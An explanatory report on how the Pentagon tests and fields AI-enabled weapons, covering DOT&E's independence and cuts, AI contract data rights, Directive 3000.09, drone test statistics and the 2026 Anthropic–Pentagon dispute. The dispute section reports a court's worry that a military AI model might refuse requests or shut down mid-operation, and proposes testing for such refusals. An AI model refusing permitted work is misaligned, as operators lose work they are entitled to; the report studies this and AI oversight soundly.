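The government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States in 1962, but it has far less influence over AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford research finding that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 and that corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion that year. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies worth up to $200 million each, or up to $800 million in total, which is about 0.3 per cent of corporate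 investment in 2024. Investment and sales aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to show that the Pentagon can't steer these companies through its purchases alone.

Companies often offer a product before the government has decided what it needs. GAO describes a federal agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot it had not asked for. Buying products this way can bring new technology into service quickly, but the contract may contain no performance requirement to test against.

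The government still has missions, secret data and test ranges that companies need, and it can refuse to buy. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting AI for its XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Where the military is the main customer, as it is for small attack drones, competitions like the Gauntlets can still push manufacturers much as Minuteman did.

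### Why promoters make poor judges

Programme managers are more likely to lose money and time if they report a serious fault than if they report steady progress. This incentive can make test results misleading even if nobody lies. Suppose a drone must succeed on 85 per cent of its missions and succeeds on 28 of 40, or 70 per cent. The programme office reviews the 12 failures and excludes eight because a soldier pressed the wrong button or the wind was unusual. The score is now 28 of 32, or 88 per cent, and the drone passes. Each exclusion may have sounded reasonable, but an evaluator with no stake in the drone is more likely to apply the scoring rules agreed beforehand.

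This conflict of interest existed long before Congress acted on it. The Army rushed the M16 rifle to American troops in Vietnam without fixing known ammunition and jamming problems, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*

A later dispute concerned the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. According to press accounts, the gun turned towards the reviewing stand during a demonstration in February 1982, and officers dived for cover. The Army still ordered production that year.

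Congress created DOT&E, the operational test office, in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) names the M16 and the Sergeant York gun's test failures among the scandals that led to the vote. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it, because tests had shown that it was not worth the further cost. According to Defense News, Congress gave DOT&E responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

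The law protects the director in several ways. The President appoints a civilian to the post, with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The director is independent of every official responsible for buying weapons and can take concerns to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. According to the version of the law on PolicyRisk, the services must promptly report their operational test results to the director, who may advise on developmental testing but not run it.

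These protections have limits. The services still conduct the tests, and Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the military staff involved "ultimately answer to the service". Members of Congress tried and failed to abolish the office in the defence bill for fiscal 1996. A draft for fiscal 2015 would have required it not to delay programmes unnecessarily, but that attempt also failed. However, the law does not set the number of staff, which allowed the Secretary of Defense to cut it in 2025.

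### The 2025 reorganisation

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. He estimated that this would save $300 million a year. GAO's June 2026 audit of the changes includes counts of authorised civilian posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
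| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team had almost recovered by January, while the land team had about a quarter of its former posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports another count from the same audit, of 126 civilian positions in the office before the cuts, 106 of them filled. The cut to 30 was therefore 66 or 76 per cent, depending on the starting figure.

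The number of programmes that DOT&E oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. Some programmes had ended or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight, so not every removal was a loss of scrutiny. Dividing programmes by posts gives about three per post before the cuts, nearly six in June 2025 and just under four in January 2026.

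Those ratios leave out the contractors. Hegseth's memo ended the support that DOT&E received from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. GAO found that this disrupted access to the data for about two months. The remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

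DOT&E's oversight is thinnest for the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding that skips many traditional steps. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight. DOT&E staff fear that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report that any service had done so deliberately, but the Army's air-launched drones had already left DOT&E's list after their purchasing route changed.

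The audit is strong evidence that the office can do less than it could before the cuts. It does not identify a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, and the warnings about that risk come from employees who have an interest in a larger office. But such a fault would be hard to find, since the people who would have documented it have left. The Pentagon has not published an analysis supporting its claim that the lost work was redundant. Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties, but for fiscal 2027 the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft.

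### Removing the public reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website, which led to a public dispute in August. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Babel. Readers now officially need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to staff and contractors after a background check.

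The Pentagon argues that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, because language models make such profiles quicker to compile, but removing the links does little to address it. POGO found that on 17 August anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the same public website, and the group has published its own archive. Foreign governments have also had up to 25 years to copy the reports.

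Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August demanding that he restore the reports. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling, and POGO cites another law requiring the Pentagon to post such reports online. Winslow Wheeler, a former budget analyst for Congress, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had already lost most of their force. The Biden administration had also tried to restrict the reports but backed down after public criticism.

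Congress can still receive the findings, but outside engineers, journalists and taxpayers lose an independent check on what the services and manufacturers say. Without the fiscal 2025 report, for example, the public would probably not have learned that the Navy's new infrared pod needed repeated restarts in flight. The Pentagon could remove sensitive details from future reports and still publish whether each test was adequate and whether the system passed.

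### The case for reform

Critics of the old system also argue, with good reason, that testers who first see a weapon when its design is finished can find faults only when repairs are expensive. If a wiring fault costs $50,000 per aircraft to repair, finding it after the factory has built 1,000 aircraft instead of one raises the total cost from $50,000 to $50 million.

In its December 2025 audit of test policy, GAO called the Pentagon's traditional testing "reactive". It compared the Pentagon's test policies with practices at leading companies, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO also reviewed planning documents from selected programmes and found no evidence that the programmes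 had implemented the practices.

Some of the delay comes from habit. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers had typically withheld their findings until someone signed the final report. If sign-off takes three months and the developer releases new software every two weeks, about six more versions will come out before the developer learns of a fault. Money is another obstacle, because testers often depend on the programme they are testing to pay for digital tools.

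GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In November 2025, before GAO published the audit, Hegseth ordered a broader reform of weapons buying. He told the department to modernise test ranges and adapt its methods, but also to reduce test oversight. He explained why in a speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Delays in delivering a weapon can lead to deaths, so he may be right to accept more uncertainty about some purchases. But a unit that receives a weapon with unmeasured risks takes those risks into combat, where they become operational risks.

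The reform would be safer if the new methods were ready. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, support much of the reform. They want to count results from developmental tests towards operational evaluation and to make more use of simulation and automated testing. But they also write that the tools for automating realistic tests are still close to prototypes, and that the Pentagon is losing experienced testers before it has replacements. Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin both used to run DOT&E, so they are likely to value the office, but they also know its work first-hand.

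Their main example is a simulator for the F-35 fighter. The programme underestimated how hard it would be to build, abandoned the first design and started again. The second version worked well enough to support the decision on full-rate production, but it became operational only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults testers then found were more expensive to correct. The example is a reason to invest in testing earlier and not to cut staff in the expectation that a simulator will soon replace them.

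Testing can start earlier and still be judged independently if testers work with developers from the start and share faults the same day, while different people make the final evaluation. The law already supports this division by keeping the director out of developmental testing except as an adviser. Congress could also make early tests easier to arrange. A House Armed Services Committee proposal for fiscal 2027 would create a central register of test sites, including private and university ones, and allow regional test hubs. GAO has also recommended that middle-tier programmes start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

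### Data rights and hidden test data

An independent office can't check a vendor's AI if the contract gives it nothing to test. Data rights are the government's legal permissions to use, copy and share a product's data, software and outputs. Each additional right would let the army check more of the rocket-launcher detector.

| What the contract gives the army | What the army can check |
|---|---|
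| The vendor's own test report | Whether the reported score meets the requirement |
| The right to run the model on the army's images | Recall and false alarms on images the vendor has not seen |
| Notice of each update, and the right to test it | Whether the new version is worse |
| A record of the training data | Whether test images, or near copies, were used in training |
| The right to share outputs and results | Whether independent evaluators reach the same conclusion |

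The army doesn't necessarily need the vendor's source code. In NIST's face recognition tests, companies submit software that NIST runs on its own computers, using images the companies never see. This compromise protects both the vendor's trade secrets and the government's test images.

Keeping test images hidden is harder when a model runs only on the vendor's servers, because testers have to send the images there. Unless the contract forbids the vendor from keeping them, the test set may stay hidden only until the first test. The army could use a fresh portion of its images for each test, or require a copy of the model that runs on government computers. In April 2025 guidance, the White House budget office said that agencies should test with data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the data in actual use.

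GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that contracts often left out such terms. The Pentagon initially funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get the technology quickly. Officials later discovered that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. They have since added performance measures to new contracts, and now give several vendors small contracts to test their products before making a larger purchase. Maven's staff also held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting officers, but still wanted more training.

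Civilian agencies had similar trouble. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy AI for disaster planning because a new one would have taken too long. It then could not require the vendor to test the system after the purchase. Another system assessed storm damage from aerial images, but FEMA had not obtained the rights to share the results with other federal and state agencies. FEMA has since retired both systems.

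GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they cannot be used to estimate how common these problems are across the government, but in these cases agencies learned the same lessons separately. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed to create one. A shared set of contract clauses would be especially useful to a small programme office that has never bought AI before. The office would still have to decide which tests to run, since NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

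### The British arrangement

Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E, which reports publicly every year on whether weapons work. The Defence Safety Authority, which the Ministry of Defence set up in 2015, is independent of the services and can stop unsafe activities, but it judges safety, not usefulness in battle.

The UK Ministry of Defence relies mainly on the organisations that develop and use each AI system to assure it. Joint Service Publication 936, the ministry's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, requires them to do so throughout the system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for oversight. This spreads the work among people who know the systems, so a staff shortage in one central office is less likely to delay assurance across the board. But the arrangement also leaves much of the judging to organisations that want the system to succeed.

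QinetiQ, a private company, runs many of the military's test ranges under a contract that the ministry extended in 2025 to last until 2033. A long contract makes it easier to invest in ranges. But QinetiQ also sells military equipment, including robots, so the ministry has to keep the company's testing separate from its sales.

The Ajax armoured vehicle, which is not an AI system, shows why the lack of an independent evaluator matters. The ministry halted trials in 2021 after noise and vibration harmed soldiers. In early November 2025 it declared the vehicle ready for initial service, after officials had assured the responsible minister that it was safe. Later that month about 30 soldiers became ill after using it on an exercise, and the Army paused its use again. An independent evaluator might also have wrongly concluded that the vehicle was safe, but would have had less reason to want it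 in service.

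## Deciding to field a system and testing it again afterwards

The officials who decide whether to field a system rarely test it themselves. Like the British minister responsible for Ajax, they rely on what others tell them, so their decision depends on which evidence reaches them and whether anyone has told them what is missing from it.

### Who decides

Several people usually have to agree before an American unit receives a new weapon. A senior purchasing official decides whether to produce it, lawyers check whether it is lawful, a security official allows its software onto military networks, and a commander decides whether to use it in an operation. The Pentagon's system safety standard requires more senior people to approve more serious risks. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's chief purchasing official can accept a high one.

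They could all approve the reconnaissance drone without noticing that nobody has flown it with satellite navigation jammed. The lawyer has no reason to ask, and the security official looks at the software's defences against intruders. The army can prevent this by giving everyone the same short paper. It should identify the exact version, give the operating envelope, set out the result for each claim, and list any claims that have no evidence. It should also describe how well the unit does the job today, because even a drone that misses its requirement may be an improvement.

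### Four purchasing routes

How much testing a system gets before the decision to field it depends partly on how the Pentagon buys it. The table shows the acquisition routes as the law and the Pentagon's instructions described them before the 2026 revisions.

| Route | Meant for | Tests before fielding | What officials can waive or leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major programme | Large weapons, such as fighters and ships | Developmental, operational and, for many systems, live-fire tests before full-rate production | The Secretary can waive full live-fire tests that are too expensive and impractical, but must tell Congress how the programme will evaluate the system instead |
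| Middle tier | Prototypes and nearly finished products that units should have within five years | A test strategy and a demonstration under operational conditions | Many of the traditional steps; each programme adapts its tests |
| Urgent need | Equipment for a current or imminent operation, within two years | A short operational assessment | Most tests; a known fault need not stop deployment, but the person who decides must hear about it |
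| Software | A first usable release within a year, then regular updates | Automated tests and evaluation by users | Few fixed tests to waive; each programme writes its own strategy |

The urgent route is the most open of the four about possible faults, because it allows for faulty equipment and requires someone to tell the decision-maker. It suits a jammer that troops need next month, but is much less suitable for a system that will stay in service for ten years, unless someone later does the missing tests. The software route is designed for frequent change, but its users judge whether a release is valuable, and they may not notice a drone's rare errors.

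The drone will follow the wrong van just as often whichever office bought it. If an army moves the drone from one acquisition route to another, it should therefore carry over the list of unsupported claims and the tests it has not yet run.

### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Some test requirements come from laws and others only from Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The board cannot waive the operational test that the law requires before a major programme enters full-rate production. But the rule that testers of AI must hold data the developer has never seen comes from the 2024 manual, so the board could apparently waive it.

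Some waivers are sensible. A requirement to print and sign a 200-page test plan for every software release protects nobody. To identify harmful waivers, the board could ask which claims about a system would lose their evidence. If none would, the rule was only paperwork. If nobody would know whether a drone works under jamming, the waiver should name the person who accepts that risk and the date by which testers will supply the missing evidence. Publishing at least the number and type of waivers would also let Congress see whether the board mostly removes paperwork or tests.

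### Autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

A weapon that selects its own targets may need a further approval under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

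Senior officials review the weapon twice. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve it. Before fielding, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary responsible for acquisition. They have to be satisfied that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, that it stays within the time and area the commander intended, and that it stops or signals for help if it can't. The directive sets no error rate or number of trials.

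Weapons that need no senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed vehicle by shooting down incoming missiles. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fall under the second exemption, despite the shootdowns of 2003. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the weapon's legal review.

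Suppose the army arms its reconnaissance drone. As long as the drone attacks only the vehicle that the operator marked, it counts as semi-autonomous. If a software update lets it choose another vehicle after it loses the first, it becomes an autonomous weapon, even though its hardware is unchanged. Someone therefore has to check the update notes against the directive. The directive requires regression tests when a weapon changes after its operational test, to check that the change has not weakened its critical safety features. A large enough change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

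The 2023 version was still in force in the summer of 2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" still lacked a clear definition. Because the directive is a policy rather than a law, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

### The January 2026 strategy

The AI strategy Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 set the 30-day deadline for adopting leading AI models and the July demonstration deadline, which the department missed. The strategy also calls for measures of how much new AI helps the mission, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026.

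The same strategy changed what the department means by "responsible AI". The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and published a plan in 2022 with 64 lines of work for applying them. Two of the principles directly concern testing. AI should be reliable, which includes being tested for its stated uses throughout its life, and governable, which includes being able to be switched off. The January strategy says that responsible AI means using models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. The absence of such restrictions doesn't show how often a model is wrong. The strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. GAO still describes the ethical principles as the basis of responsible AI, so the new definition seems to have been added to them.

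The strategy's case for speed is that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI. Arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose a unit flies 100 missions a month and 60 succeed with its present equipment. A new drone would raise that to 85, but there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden fault would limit it to 40. If the army fields the drone at once, it can expect 76 successes a month (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40). If it first spends a month on a test that is certain to reveal any fault, it gets 60 successes that month and can expect 80 a month afterwards (0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60), because it would keep the old equipment if the drone failed.

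The test therefore means 16 fewer successes in the first month and four more in each later month that the fault would have gone unnoticed. It produces more successes overall only if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than five months. An army that can keep good records and withdraw a drone quickly has a good case for fielding early, while one that can do neither should test for longer first. But the calculation counts every failure as one lost mission. If the fault makes the drone follow the wrong vehicles, people may die, and five months is far too long to leave it undetected.

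Kane and Chaudhry accept the strategy's argument that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they think the department also needs policies, trained people and infrastructure to evaluate models that do many tasks and change constantly. They expect that without these, a few enthusiastic offices will use AI and the rest will avoid it, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI had similarly argued that trust would speed up adoption.

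They make the same criticism of a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which repeated the 30-day deadline. The memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. This is their strongest point, since testing is unlikely to happen without staff or money. Their prediction about trust is less certain. The number of Maven users roughly doubled during 2026 without published accuracy figures, so a lack of evidence has not stopped people from using that system.

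### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and its largest military customer, the Pentagon, disagreed in public about whether a model was fit for a particular use. Anthropic had supplied a special version of its model, Claude, to American national security agencies since March 2025. The terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

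Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because of reliability, whereas it refused surveillance mainly because of rights. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine and said that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

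The Pentagon objected that a company should not decide how the armed forces fight. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". But he said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

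Anthropic refused, saying new contract wording from the Pentagon had "made virtually no progress" on its two concerns (Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands*, 2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

Two courts have since ruled differently on the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism and blocked the government-wide ban. She noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News,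 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

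Neither ruling settles whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing of the model, but its statement gives no error rates, scenarios or threshold for "reliable enough". The Pentagon has not published a test showing the opposite. "Fully autonomous weapons" also covers very different systems, from a last-second defence against missiles at sea to a drone that searches a town for fighters. These need different tests, and a language model might be unsuitable for both, for example because it is too slow for the first and lacks the judgement for the second.

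Testers could also examine the government's fear of a shutdown. The California order records that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms, and that the safeguard in the military version could not interfere with the model's behaviour. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, as the commercial version did with some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Testers could check for such refusals by sending the military version 299 realistic requests. If it refused none, they could be 95 per cent confident that it would refuse fewer than about 1 per cent of similar requests.

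A military customer could treat a supplier's warning as it treats a manufacturer's load limit for a crane. The supplier knows how the model tends to fail, but the customer knows the mission, so the customer could exceed the limit after it has run its own independent tests and a named official has accepted the remaining risk. A contract clause allowing "any lawful use" does not replace these steps, because a weapon can be lawful to use and still miss its target half the time. Punishing suppliers for such warnings may lead other companies to withhold what they know about their models' weaknesses.

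### What GAO found in ten AI projects

Units and officials can check whether an AI system meets the Pentagon's responsible AI principles only if someone has turned those principles into requirements. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. GAO surveyed ten of them. Four had no requirements that matched the principles, and the people responsible for three of the ten were unsure whether anyone was monitoring the system continuously. The Pentagon had filled only three of ten posts for overseeing responsible AI.

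Ten cases are too few to estimate how common these gaps are. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, the share of all uses without matching requirements could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. But GAO picked them from selected parts of the department, so the true share might lie outside that range. The survey does disprove any claim that every AI project has such requirements. If only 5 per cent of projects lacked them, a random sample of ten would include four or more such projects only about once in 1,000 surveys.

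The staffing figure is a count of posts rather than an estimate from a sample. An office with seven out of ten posts vacant cannot closely follow hundreds of projects. GAO recommended that the Pentagon's AI office address its staff shortage and define who does what in the department-wide group that discusses responsible AI.

### Keeping the evidence current

A fielding decision is easier to defend if it includes a plan to check whether it was wrong. The army can release the system to one unit first and compare that unit with others that don't yet have it. Evaluators outside the programme office should receive the unit's complete logs, including those from uneventful missions.

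Software can warn of unfamiliar images, and it can also raise an alarm when a model's confidence changes or a safety monitor intervenes more often than usual. An alarm can be false, for example when fresh snow triggers it but the drone still performs well. The software may also miss a new kind of decoy, so the army has to check the results of some missions against another source as well.

Operators should report near misses as well as accidents, and their reports should reach every unit that uses the same software, since those units share its faults. People will report more if their commander does not punish them for reporting and if they hear what happened as a result.

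Test evidence should also have an expiry date. It can expire when the software changes, when the unit moves to a new region, when an alarm goes off, or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Field results can help the army set that period. If the drone's success rate starts at 94 per cent and falls by one percentage point a month as the enemy adapts, it will reach the 90 per cent requirement after four months, so the army might plan a new test after three. When the evidence expires, someone has to review the latest results and decide again whether to field the drone, but the drone need not be grounded.

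Lastly, the army needs a rehearsed plan for withdrawing the system. Withdrawing software that many offices use can take months. The President ordered agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was still completing the move on its classified systems. This was an administrative phase-out, and the department might have acted faster if the model had been giving dangerous answers. But staff who had built their work around it would still have needed a tested replacement, or the skill to do the work without it.

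### The reconnaissance drone after an update

Suppose the drone's manufacturer retrains the vision model to work better on wet roads. The army first goes through the assurance case and marks the evidence that the update affects.

| Part of the claim | Does the old evidence still apply? | What the army does |
|---|---|---|
| The drone finds the marked vehicle | Only weakly, because the vision model has changed | Tests on stored images, in simulation and in flight |
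| It rarely follows the wrong one | Only weakly, for the same reason | The same, with the two vans at the bridge |
| It stays inside the permitted area | Mostly, because the boundary program is the same | Checks that the new model leaves the program enough processor time, and tries again to lure the drone out |
| It works with satellite navigation jammed | There was never any evidence | Keeps jamming on the list of gaps |

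Regression testing starts with stored images because testing on them takes few resources. The testers run the old and new versions of the system on the same 2,000 images, each from a separate scene, and count only the images on which the results differ.

| Images | New version right, old one wrong | New version wrong, old one right | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country (1,600) | 80 | 26 | +3.4 points |
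| Villages (400) | 10 | 34 | −6 points |
| All (2,000) | 90 | 60 | +1.5 points |

The new version is better on average but worse in villages. If the versions were equally good there, a split as uneven as 34 to 10 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The army could approve the update for open country and keep the old version for villages, but crews would then have to choose the right version before each launch. The army instead sends the village images back to the manufacturer, which corrects the model. The testers check the corrected version on village images that the manufacturer has not seen.

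They then run simulated missions that include every failure the drone has had, and finally they fly it. They plan 46 flights on different days and routes, half of them in villages, and will accept one failure. If the drone passes, they can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time in those conditions. A test of 29 flights with no failures allowed would give the same confidence, but a drone that really succeeds 98 per cent of the time would pass it only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the longer test. The drone succeeds on 45 of the 46 flights.

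One battalion receives the corrected version and flies about 50 missions a week. The army sets an alarm to go off if there are ten or more failures in a week. If the drone still succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the alarm will go off by chance about one week in 40. If the success rate drops to 75 per cent, the alarm has an 84 per cent chance of going off each week. A drop to 85 per cent would trigger it only about one week in five, so evaluators should also add up the results over several weeks.

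These counts can miss flights in which the drone follows the wrong van, so the army also has to compare a random sample of records with another source, such as a second drone. It needs 149 checked missions without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 2 per cent. At 20 checks a month, this would take more than seven months. If the manufacturer updates the model every three months, the army would never finish checking a version before the next arrived. It can check 50 missions a month, ask for fewer updates, or accept that this claim will have weaker support than the others.

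In the second month, a check finds that a drone followed the wrong van after a bridge. The army tells every unit with this version to stop following vehicles that pass under cover, and decides to go back to the old version until the manufacturer has repaired the fault. Five technicians, each taking ten minutes per drone, need nearly seven hours to switch 200 drones. The army can estimate this because it practised on ten drones before the release. During that rehearsal, it also found that the old version could not read the latest map files.

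### Autonomous Warfare Command and Congress

The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command that could take over much of this work for drones. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and it would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In July, he had put one manager in charge of buying uncrewed systems (Williams (2026), in *Under new management*).

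According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 31 December to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress, until 7 January 2027 to choose a commander and until 1 October 2027 to have the command ready for its first work. The command's mission is to bring the forces and industry together to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly. A new unified command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law.

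No testing duties for the command appear to be public. It could help a great deal by collecting logs from all the services in one format and telling every unit about faults that any one of them finds. But a command that helps to buy drones, trains units to use them and is judged by how fast units adopt them would have the same reasons as any programme office to score tests generously. Congress could let it run trials and collect data, but leave the final evaluation to DOT&E and the services' test organisations.

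The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed more explicit duties in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would turn the review under Directive 3000.09 into law and set criteria for testing autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reports. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. DOT&E would have to ensure that such weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems and a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

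The record of failures could be the most useful of these measures, because a fault found by one service often matters to another that uses the same software. The record would need to include the number of missions flown and use common definitions, so that the Navy and the Army count failures the same way. DOT&E would also need staff for its new duties, despite the proposed cut to its budget. The committee's draft provisions will become law only if both houses pass them in a final bill and the President signs it.
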